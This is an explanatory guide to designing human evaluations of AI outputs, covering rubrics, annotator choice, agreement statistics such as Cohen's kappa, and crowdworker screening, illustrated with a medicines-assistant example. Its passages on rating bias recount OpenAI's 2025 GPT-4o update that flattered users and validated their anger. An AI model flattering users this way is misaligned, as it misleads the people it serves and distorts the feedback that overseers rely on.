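# Designing human evaluation of AI outputs: choosing annotators, writing rubrics, and when one expert is enough

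## What a human evaluation of AI outputs consists of

Human evaluation of AI means having people judge what an AI system produces. Developers and researchers use it when software cannot check the output. Medical advice, for example, can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a warning the patient needs. The result depends on who judges, what written standard they apply, and how many people judge each output.

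Suppose an AI assistant answers patients' questions about their medicines, and a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Somebody has to decide whether the assistant's one-paragraph reply is good enough, then judge replies to enough other questions for the verdicts to describe the assistant's overall performance.

The question and its reply make up one *item*. *Annotators*, whom many papers call raters, judge the items; here they might be pharmacists. They work from a *rubric*, a set of written criteria with rules and examples. One criterion could require the reply to name any serious interaction between the drug asked about and the drugs the patient already takes. Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys, so a reply that omits this fails this criterion. One annotator's judgement of one item on one criterion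 is a *rating*. A rule then combines each item's ratings into a verdict, and the verdicts into a reported score, such as a 91% pass rate.

The combining rule deserves more attention than it gets, because it can change the assistant's score even when no rating changes. Suppose two pharmacists pass the ibuprofen reply and a third fails it. The reply passes under majority rule, but fails under a rule that any single fail is decisive. The stricter rule has an advantage on a safety criterion, because the one pharmacist who objects may be the only one who noticed the problem. But it also counts every careless fail against the assistant.

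The evaluation in *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* has all of these parts. Five physicians with ophthalmology backgrounds rated chatbot answers about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The researchers first trained them on the scoring criteria, with examples of unsafe responses, and removed the chatbots' names where they could so that expectations would not bias the ratings. Each physician marked every answer as safe or potentially unsafe, and the majority decided the verdict. The physicians also scored each answer's accuracy and empathy on scales.

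Evaluators can also score parts of an answer instead of the whole. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* put four patient questions about 20 cancer drugs to the assistants Copilot and Gemini and compared the statements in their answers with expert fact sheets. An answer's accuracy was a weighted sum of its true, partly true and false statements, and averaged 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. The researchers could not compute accuracy for four of the 471 answers, because none of their statements matched the fact sheets. Leaving out so few answers hardly matters, but it means that a reply with none of the relevant information cannot lower the accuracy score. Readers therefore also need the completeness score, which the researchers measured separately.

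### What people use the results for

The most familiar use of human evaluation is to compare AI systems with each other or with people. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience read replies to 70 real medication queries from health professionals without knowing whether a physician or ChatGPT had written them. All three preferred the physicians' replies. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants, but the blinded design would work equally well today.

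Ratings are also used to decide whether a system may go into use, and on what terms. In a Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first of three phases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew over the first five months. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. The figure is 97% if either physician's approval counts, but this rule could only increase the score because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved.

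State officials gave the medical licensing board another summary of the pilot. Their slides, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, but how reassuring it is depends on how often the clinicians agree with each other.

Developers also train models on ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. In the update the post explains, one signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Rating errors do more damage in training than in a comparison, because the model learns to reproduce whatever was wrongly rated highly.

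The remaining use of human evaluation is checking LLM judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs. They are cheap enough to rate thousands of items, but someone has to check that their ratings agree with human ones. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) collected three human votes on each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, and its LLM judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in HealthBench, OpenAI's test built on 5,000 medical scenarios, the LLM judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another.

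Such results do not carry over from one task to the next. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, an LLM judge rated 45.0% of 6,291 rheumatology answers as fully in line with clinical guidelines and another 44.2% as partly so, but its ratings of guideline adherence agreed only weakly with physicians' assessments. Based on this comparison with physicians, the researchers advised caution about the judge's estimates.

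### Rating formats

Pass/fail is the simplest format. The annotator judges, for example, whether the reply names the interaction. The format suits criteria with a threshold and decisions about release, but a reply that barely passes counts the same as an excellent one.

A rating scale records how well an output meets a criterion. For example, an annotator might score the clarity of a reply about ibuprofen from 1 to 5. Unless the rubric describes each score, one pharmacist may give a 4 to a reply that another gives a 3.

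In a pairwise choice, the annotator sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Annotators don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, and they can pick up differences too small to change a score. But the result only ranks one reply against the other. If both replies omit the kidney risk, the annotator will still choose one, perhaps the friendlier, and the data won't show that both were unsafe. For the medicines assistant, pairwise choice can help a developer pick between two versions, but it can't establish that either is fit for patients.

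*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) directly compares scoring with pairwise choice in judgments of image aesthetics. It converts annotators' scores into the choices those scores imply and compares these with real choices on the same 612 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the real choices reached 0.373 and the implied choices 0.306. This is a modest advantage for pairwise choice, and the result may differ for text.

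No single judgement format dominates research on generated text. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed papers that used people to evaluate long-form text. Binary judgements such as pass/fail appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise choice in 22%, scales with steps labelled in words in 22%, and purely numeric scales in 21%, with some papers using more than one format.

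### Random error, bias and validity

The same person can judge the same outputs differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between pairs of responses and then judged the same pairs again three days later. Across 75 comparisons, they favoured the same response both times in 68% of cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

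Such wavering is *random error* if it has no consistent direction, and it shrinks as more ratings are collected. Suppose each pharmacist gives the wrong pass/fail verdict on 20% of items, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three are (0.2³ = 0.008), for a total of 10.4%. With five pharmacists, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of items. Random error in the reported score also shrinks as more items are rated, because mistakes on different items partly cancel.

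*Bias* is error in a consistent direction, and adding more ratings of the same kind does not remove it. If one pharmacist is too lenient on vague replies, that pharmacist's next thousand ratings will have the same problem. Adding other pharmacists helps if their habits differ, but it doesn't correct an error they all share, such as one caused by a rubric that never mentions kidney risk.

OpenAI encountered a shared bias among a very large number of users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. More ratings from the same users would not have corrected this. Before release, small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version,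 while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' preference and later called that the wrong decision.

The same distinction separates *reliability* from *validity*. Ratings are reliable if repeating the process, with the same annotators or others, gives the same result. They are valid if they measure what the evaluation is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates this with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong, and one that jumps about at random, which cannot be accurate in any useful sense. Agreement among annotators is evidence of reliability, but it cannot show that they are right.

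A case from the rheumatology study shows how annotators could agree and be wrong. One chatbot answer stated that no drug of a certain class had specific approval for a form of spinal arthritis. The guideline loaded into the chatbot supported this, but regulators had since approved such drugs. Annotators who checked the answer against that guideline would all have passed it. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* reports that its reviewers agreed closely on which answers about mouth ulcers were safe (0.855, where 1 is perfect), but cautions that this describes consistency and does not establish validity.

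### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of *inter-annotator agreement* is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same rating. Its weakness is that people agree by luck, and they do so often when one rating is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two pharmacists judge the same 100 replies from the medicines assistant, and each passes 80.

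| | Pharmacist B passes | Pharmacist B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Pharmacist A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 replies, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each had assigned 80 passes and 20 fails at random. Both would pass a given reply with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

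The pharmacists agreed on 80% of the replies, but their kappa was only 0.375. The table shows why the kappa deserves attention. At least one pharmacist failed 30 of the replies, and both failed only 10 of those, so a developer who wants to know which replies are dangerous has two rather different lists.

Researchers often label kappa values with words, and by the usual convention 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", but the cut-offs are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how the ratings are distributed, and as *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out, it can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. This may partly explain why kappa for safety was only 0.25 in *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy*, where 80% of answers received the top safety score.

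Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and scales where ratings of 4 and 5 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 5.

### How researchers run evaluations in practice

Mei and colleagues give the most detailed account of current practice, at least in computational linguistics. They started with 9,172 papers from the field's main conferences from 2023 to 2025, sampled papers from the last two years, and read in full the 284 sampled papers in which people evaluated long-form text.

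| What the paper reports | Share of 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines given to annotators | 52% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| How the authors resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Any procedure to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Power analysis to set the number of items | 0% |

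Among papers that reported the numbers, the median evaluation had three annotators and 170 items. Among papers that explained how disagreements were settled, majority vote was the most common method, ahead of averaging and discussion to reach consensus.

A power analysis calculates in advance how many items an evaluation needs to detect a difference of a given size. Without one, the evaluation may be too small to detect that difference. Suppose the medicines assistant would pass on 90% of all the questions patients might ask. On a random sample of the median size, 170 questions, it could score anywhere from roughly 85% to 95%, even with flawless ratings. A rival that scores three points higher on another such sample may be no better.

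Half of the 284 papers also used LLM judges. Mei and colleagues did not see obviously better reporting in papers that used human ratings to check these judges, even though faults in the ratings carry over to a judge validated against them.

These figures describe what authors reported, and they may have done more. Mei and colleagues' coders, who had three weeks of training, gave credit for any mention of a practice, whether or not it was adequate. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract similar details on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. They found that papers reported annotator training for only 18.7% of tasks, and documented tasks less fully when the purpose was to evaluate a model than when it was to build a dataset. They do not assume that researchers skipped the practices they left unreported.

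How far to extend that benefit of the doubt probably depends on the practice. Studies that don't report guidelines probably had some, since few researchers would ask people to judge text without instructions. Researchers are much less likely to have run a power analysis without reporting it, because they would have every reason to mention it.

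## Deciding whether there is one standard or several

Before recruiting annotators or writing a rubric, the evaluator has to decide whether annotators should apply one standard or give their own views. If two annotators disagree about whether the medicines assistant gave the correct dose, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator should find out who. If they disagree about whether its reply sounds condescending, both may have reported their reactions accurately, and "correcting" one of them would destroy the information the evaluator wanted. A low kappa therefore means something has gone wrong with the dose ratings, but for tone it may reflect real differences in how people react to the reply.

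The decision also largely determines whom to recruit, as Bhandari (2023) argues in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. If annotators give their own views, the evaluator needs people whose views matter, such as members of the group that a post attacks. If they apply a precise codebook, Bhandari thinks people with no connection to the subject will do. That doesn't hold in medicine, where annotators must be able to recognise a drug interaction to apply even a precise rule about it.

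### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

The usual names for the two approaches come from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). In *prescriptive annotation*, the evaluator writes one belief about the correct labels into guidelines, and annotators apply it even if they disagree. In *descriptive annotation*, annotators give their own judgement, and the evaluator treats the spread of answers much like survey results. Neither is better in general. Prescriptive annotation suits a company that moderates posts under a content policy, because its labels need to follow that policy. A researcher studying how people differ about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, which records those differences.

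The main advantage of prescriptive annotation is that every disagreement points to a problem to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Agreement is therefore a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But writing them requires knowledge of both the subject and the data, and annotators need training and time to consult them. Google's *General Guidelines* (2024), for people who rate search results, run to about 170 pages. They tell raters to follow the instructions and examples and to set aside their opinions, religious beliefs and political views. But they also tell raters to represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for, so even this very prescriptive scheme relies on raters knowing things that aren't in the guidelines.

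No guidelines cover every item, so annotators use personal judgement for the rest. The more serious risk is that whoever picks the one belief that everyone will apply may disregard minority beliefs. Röttger and colleagues warn that this can happen if the people who hold those beliefs have no part in the choice.

Descriptive annotation needs much less instruction but many more people. Representing a population's views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, which few projects can afford. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. The labels are also harder to interpret, because without a specified right answer the evaluator can't easily tell a real difference of belief from carelessness. If the evaluator then takes a majority vote, that discards most of what the extra annotators contributed.

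Not all disagreement in descriptive data is worth keeping, either. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates differences of opinion, which persist however much annotators know, from disagreement that shrinks when annotators get missing context, expertise or time. For example, if a patient calls a reply curt because the screen cut off its last paragraph, the rating reflects missing context rather than an opinion about the full reply's tone.

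Röttger and colleagues' main complaint is that most creators of language datasets never decided how much personal judgement they wanted, so their labels neither record an interpretable range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. One hate speech dataset they reviewed gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but several invited a personal response, such as whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. An evaluator would make the same mistake by asking pharmacists whether the medicines assistant's reply is "appropriate". One pharmacist might fail it for the dose and another for the manner, and nobody could tell afterwards which objection a fail represents.

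### What detailed guidelines achieve

Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment to show the contrast. They recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, and only the question and the guidance differed between groups.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
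|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group saw the same question as the prescriptive group, but instead of detailed guidelines they had only a definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. They agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions did, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. People given only a short definition probably use their own views to fill it in, so an evaluator who provides only a one-sentence definition is probably doing descriptive annotation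 by accident.

So detailed guidelines can produce agreement, though the researchers also asked the prescriptive group but not the control group to disregard their feelings, which may account for some of the difference. It is less clear how much guidelines would increase agreement elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Ordinary posts include many easy cases, where people already agree and guidelines make less difference.

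The experiment also can't show that the agreed labels are right, since people who faithfully apply a bad rule will agree just as well as people who apply a good one. A kappa of 0.78 also doesn't show that the guidelines draw the line in a fair place. The people the posts target should be among those who judge that.

A rubric and some training do not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight criteria. They had a description of every score on each five-point scale and had practised together for 90 minutes. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects differences between the responses), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By the convention the researchers used, anything below 0.40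 is poor.

The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI. One gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an "irreducible normative conflict".

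That seems too strong for somebody evaluating a particular product. The company can decide whether its assistant must state that it is an AI, and once the rule is in the rubric, almost anyone can check it. The psychiatrists can then agree on whether a response complies, even though they may still disagree about whether the rule is wise. But no one-line rule would settle their disagreement over responses about suicide, which was among the highest in the study. They probably disagreed because they tolerated different amounts of risk and had different views on how directive a chatbot should be.

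Settling a dispute by policy also means overruling somebody. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) describes annotators who marked chatbot replies as unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a user's harmful remark. Safety experts had labelled such replies safe, and the policy did not clearly cover them. A rule either way would probably raise agreement, but choosing one is a value judgment, which the evaluator should make openly instead of presenting it as a clarification.

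Even after settling on one rule, the evaluator can change the results by changing the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures of meals, dogs and clothing, and comments from online forums. Some participants judged whether each item had any of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Others saw a rule that banned those features and judged whether the item broke it. Each of the four settings had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each way. The two tasks are logically the same, but people found fewer violations when asked directly whether an item broke the rule. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothing and comments.

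Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when finding a violation could harm someone. They call the questions about features "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use that word differently. They advise collecting the judgement that the system will have to make. For the medicines assistant, "Does the reply name the kidney risk?" may be a stricter test than "Does the reply break the safety rule?", so the two sets of scores shouldn't be compared.

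### Correct answers and preferences

Guidelines can impose a standard on almost any question, but some questions have a correct answer even without them. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) build on this difference in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. They ask how to score a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) when the people labeling the items disagree. An LLM judge that passes or fails replies is one such classifier.

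There is a correct answer to whether a scan shows a tumour, so disagreement among radiologists is noise, and a good classifier gives the correct answer. Whether a joke is funny depends on the audience, so a classifier of humour should aim to match people's judgements.

This difference affects how to score an LLM judge. Suppose that 60% of patients would find any given reply from the assistant respectful, and the judge labels every reply respectful. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen patient 60% of the time. Against the majority vote of three patients, its score rises to 64.8% (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and against a very large panel it approaches 100%. The judge's labels haven't changed, but the majority vote hides some of the patients' disagreement with them. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a classifier against each annotator separately and averaging the scores.

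The same caution applies to the assistant's own results. With a large enough panel, patients could judge every reply respectful by majority vote even though 40% of their ratings were negative. A developer who saw only the majority verdicts would miss the problem.

Resnick and colleagues advise getting the correct answer where one exists, at least for a sample of items. For example, a biopsy can eventually confirm what a scan showed. They prove that no fixed panel size guarantees the same score as the correct answers would give, and that a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order even when a single annotator would rank them correctly.

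They make an exception if mistakes on obvious cases matter more than mistakes on borderline ones. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether 60% or 90% of radiologists would have caught it, but the hospital may face more liability in the 90% case. Scoring against individual annotators then makes sense even though a correct answer exists, because a mistake on an obvious case contradicts more annotators' labels and so lowers the score more.

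That leaves questions with a correct answer that nobody can observe, where every mistake does equal harm. Resnick and colleagues have no principled method for these, but consider them uncommon. They may be fairly common in medical advice. A patient's dizziness either needed urgent care or didn't, and a wrong call hurts the patient however difficult the call was, but an evaluator who works from written questions never learns what happened next. A referral policy avoids this problem by defining what the assistant should have done with the information it had. The score then measures compliance with the policy, so its value depends on how good the policy is.

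### Rater equivalence

Scores against individual people are hard to interpret. If patients disagree a lot among themselves, 60% agreement with a random patient may be as good as any judge could do. Resnick and colleagues' solution is *rater equivalence*, the number of people whose combined answers predict another person's answer as well as the classifier does. The calculation is simple in outline:

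1. Collect several independent labels for each item.
2. Set aside one label per item, and score the classifier against these.
3. Form panels of one, two, three or more people from the remaining labels, combine each panel's labels into a prediction, and score it against the labels set aside.
4. Repeat with different labels set aside, and average the scores for each panel size.
5. Find the panel size whose average score equals the classifier's.

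Rater equivalence need not be a whole number. A value of 2.39 corresponds to a panel with three people on 39% of items and two on the rest.

Resnick and colleagues applied the measure to three existing datasets. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.24 people, or 7.63 after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. A classifier that predicted whether people would find news events credible was worth 0.48, so asking one person to judge half of the events would have been about as informative. The third case used Reddit votes to predict which of two images people would prefer. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but the votes were worth only 2.39 people.

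The way the panel's labels are combined matters a great deal, because a careless human baseline makes the software look better than it is. The Reddit figure comes from a method that learns from the other items how much a few labels reveal. When the researchers used the raw share of labels instead, a panel of one predicted the next person's choice with complete certainty and did badly, so Reddit's votes looked as good as 11.41 people.

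For the medicines assistant, rater equivalence could show whether an LLM judge of tone is good enough to use. A judge equivalent to five patients would be well worth using, though demonstrating this takes at least six patients' ratings per reply. The result would apply only to patients like those in the sample, so it makes sense to calculate it separately for groups who may react differently. The measure is much less suitable for doses, because if most pharmacists share a misconception, a judge that reproduces it will have a high rater equivalence.

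### Sorting the criteria

A content policy shows why the evaluator needs to consider both distinctions. Whether a post breaks the policy can have a correct answer, but only because somebody wrote the policy, and another company could reasonably have written a different one. So there are three possibilities for each criterion, and the evaluator can tell them apart by imagining two annotators who disagree even though both are attentive and know everything relevant.

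- **Must one of them be mistaken?** Then find the correct answer in a reliable source, and recruit people who know enough to check replies against it.
- **If not, does the organisation have a policy that settles the matter, or should it?** Then write the policy into the rubric and train annotators to apply it.
- **If neither, both answers are data.** Recruit the people whose views matter and report how their answers are spread.

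Applied to the medicines assistant, the test gives different results for different criteria.

| Criterion | If two informed people disagree | Kind of annotation | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is correct | One is mistaken | Prescriptive, from official product information | Pharmacists |
| The reply urges urgent care when needed | Both may be defensible until a policy sets the threshold | Prescriptive, from a referral policy | Clinicians trained on the policy |
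| The tone is respectful | Both answers are data | Descriptive | Patients |
| The wording is not offensive | A policy settles banned terms; other answers are data | Both | Trained annotators for banned terms; a varied group of patients for the rest |

Even dose, which looks like the easiest criterion, needs a precise question. In the United States, the usual daily maximum for ibuprofen bought without a prescription is 1,200 mg, while a doctor may prescribe up to 3,200 mg. Two pharmacists who have different patients in mind could disagree about a reply that mentions 2,400 mg without either being wrong about the facts. If the rubric specifies an adult treating a sore knee without medical advice, the 1,200 mg limit applies and only one answer is right.

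Urgent referral is the criterion that evaluators are most likely to misclassify. If a patient on lisinopril reports a swelling tongue, any informed clinician will want an emergency referral. But if the patient has taken two tablets by mistake and feels slightly dizzy, one clinician may want a call to a doctor the same day, while another may accept advice to sit down and watch for worse symptoms. If the evaluator treats this as purely a question of fact, each clinician will apply a personal threshold, much as the psychiatrists did. Treating it as a matter of opinion leaves the assistant with no standard to meet on a criterion where failure could kill someone. The organisation has to choose a threshold, with clinical advice, and take responsibility for it.

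Checking for offensive wording needs both approaches because a list of banned terms will never cover everything that patients find insulting, which also varies between social groups. A reply to an overweight patient may contain no banned word and still offend. Annotators can reliably check replies against the list, but only patients can report whether the rest of the wording offends them.

These ratings should stay separate in the results. If pharmacists and patients all score "overall quality" from 1 to 5, a courteous reply with a dangerous dose and a rude reply with the correct dose may both average 3. The developer needs to fix the dangerous dose before release, even if patients liked the tone.

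A criterion can also move from one row to another. Suppose some patients find it helpful when a reply reminds them that they should have taken their tablets on time, while others feel scolded. The company could just report the split, or it could decide that the assistant should mention a missed dose once and without blame, and add that rule to the rubric. Annotators could then check the rule prescriptively, but the company would still have to ask patients whether the new replies feel less like a scolding.

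## Choosing and screening the people who judge

An evaluator can decide whom to recruit by asking, for each criterion, what a person would have to know to notice a bad reply. This is a stricter test than asking who could understand the criterion. Someone can understand that a reply should mention drug interactions and still miss that one was left out, because the reply reads just as smoothly without it.

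The medicines assistant needs annotators with four kinds of knowledge.

| What the annotator needs | Example of a criterion | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | The reply names every serious interaction | Pharmacists |
| Experience as a user | A patient could follow the instructions at home | People who take several medicines |
| Language and culture | A Spanish reply uses the words patients use for their symptoms | Native speakers from the patients' own communities |
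| Careful reading | The reply answers the question and doesn't contradict itself | Anyone attentive |

Professional knowledge can make it harder to judge whether instructions are clear. A pharmacist who has said "take on an empty stomach" thousands of times may not notice that a patient could wonder how many hours that means.

Sometimes the evaluator can reduce how much annotators need to know. A pharmacist could list the drug interactions that a good reply to each question must name, and careful readers without pharmacy training could check replies against the list. This saves money if the developer retests the assistant after every update, because the pharmacist works once per question instead of once per reply. But the readers would catch only the mistakes the pharmacist anticipated. If a reply named every interaction on the list and then suggested a dangerous substitute for ibuprofen,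 they would probably pass it.

### Credentials and skill at rating

A pharmacist's licence is good evidence of knowledge about drugs, but much weaker evidence that the pharmacist will read the hundredth reply as carefully as the first, or apply a rule they would have written differently. The three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied had the right credentials and still agreed poorly.

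Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, used two master's students in linguistics as experts. The students separately rated 50 summaries of posts from a customer-service forum, and their kappa for overall quality was 0.23. After they met to discuss their disagreements, it rose to 0.64. When they later rated 27 software-generated summaries, their kappa before discussion was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. The new summaries may have been harder to tell apart, but the earlier discussions evidently hadn't taught the students to agree on new material. Reporting only the agreement after discussion would hide how little they agreed beforehand.

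### Experts and crowdworkers as judges of empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, LLMs and crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) judged 200 text conversations. In each conversation, one side described a personal problem and a person offered support. Four frameworks, each applied to 50 conversations, divided empathic communication into 21 components, such as validating emotions or giving unsolicited advice.

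The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings. Most of the crowd ratings came from earlier studies. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises near misses less than large disagreements.

| Whose ratings | Median weighted kappa over 21 components | Correlation with expert-expert agreement |
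|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 0.58 | – |
| Experts and LLM | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The LLM tended to agree well with the experts on components where the experts agreed well with each other, but crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only weakly correlated with agreement among the experts. The LLM was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from early 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

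Experts agreed most about behaviour that is visible in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 for whether a response gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. Visibility helped the crowdworkers less, and their agreement with the experts on practical advice was 0.34.

Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but three others marked it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding.

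The experts' advantage may reflect instruction as well as expertise. The three experts co-wrote the paper, which also introduced one of the frameworks. The LLM's prompt contained the paper's account of empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored, so the LLM had much more information about the experts' standard than most of the crowdworkers did. A study of machine translation separated the effects of expertise and instruction.

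Kumar and colleagues' results are more encouraging about training crowdworkers than their claim that it doesn't close the gap with experts. The annotators for one framework had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. When they rated whether a response expressed warmth or concern, their agreement with the median rating of three experts was 0.70, while agreement between pairs of experts was only 0.35 to 0.56. A median is easier to agree with than a single expert's rating because it is steadier. On exploring the other person's experiences, the annotators' agreement was 0.51, below the experts' 0.74 to 0.84. Still, these annotators did much better than most of the untrained ones.

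The experts may also have been the wrong people to ask. For six components of one framework, the people who had sought support also reported how the responses made them feel. Crowd ratings agreed better with these reports than expert ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both have rated everything generously, but the experts' kappa of 0.11 is still very low. If the criterion is whether patients feel heard, the evaluator should ask patients, and use communication experts for criteria such as whether the reply dismisses a worry. Users and experts can prefer different replies, as OpenAI found when users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o and some expert testers didn't.

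### What screening achieves

For criteria that need only careful reading, a few well-chosen lay annotators can agree as well as specialists do. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for such people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They admitted only US workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, then screened 200 of them in two stages.

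In the first stage, 200 workers studied definitions and examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and judged three document summaries on six yes/no criteria. One document contained an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Despite their near-perfect approval rates, 62 workers missed it. Only 26 passed this check and made at most one mistake compared with the researchers' own ratings. Of those, 12 finished the second stage, which was about an hour of further rating.

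Those 12 workers agreed with each other more than three researchers in the field did on the same task. The highest kappa between any two workers was 0.55, against 0.268 for the researchers. On a later task, eight of the 12 reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534, while 276 unscreened workers reached 0.080. Excluding the unscreened workers who had rushed or done very few items barely changed that group's alpha.

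Zhang and colleagues compared a sample of the chosen workers' ratings with expert judgements and found a correlation of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers' ratings were accurate. The screening also let through one worker who often submitted ratings in less time than it takes to read the document. Its second stage tested only whether people finished, and careless workers can finish faster than careful ones.

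In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) did most of their screening after collecting the judgments. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them. They had 420 people recruited through Prolific compare 1,352 pairs of answers, with five people judging each pair, on seven questions such as which answer was easier to follow. Average agreement (alpha) was only 0.19. The researchers then estimated each person's competence statistically from the pattern of everyone's answers and dropped roughly the weakest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41.

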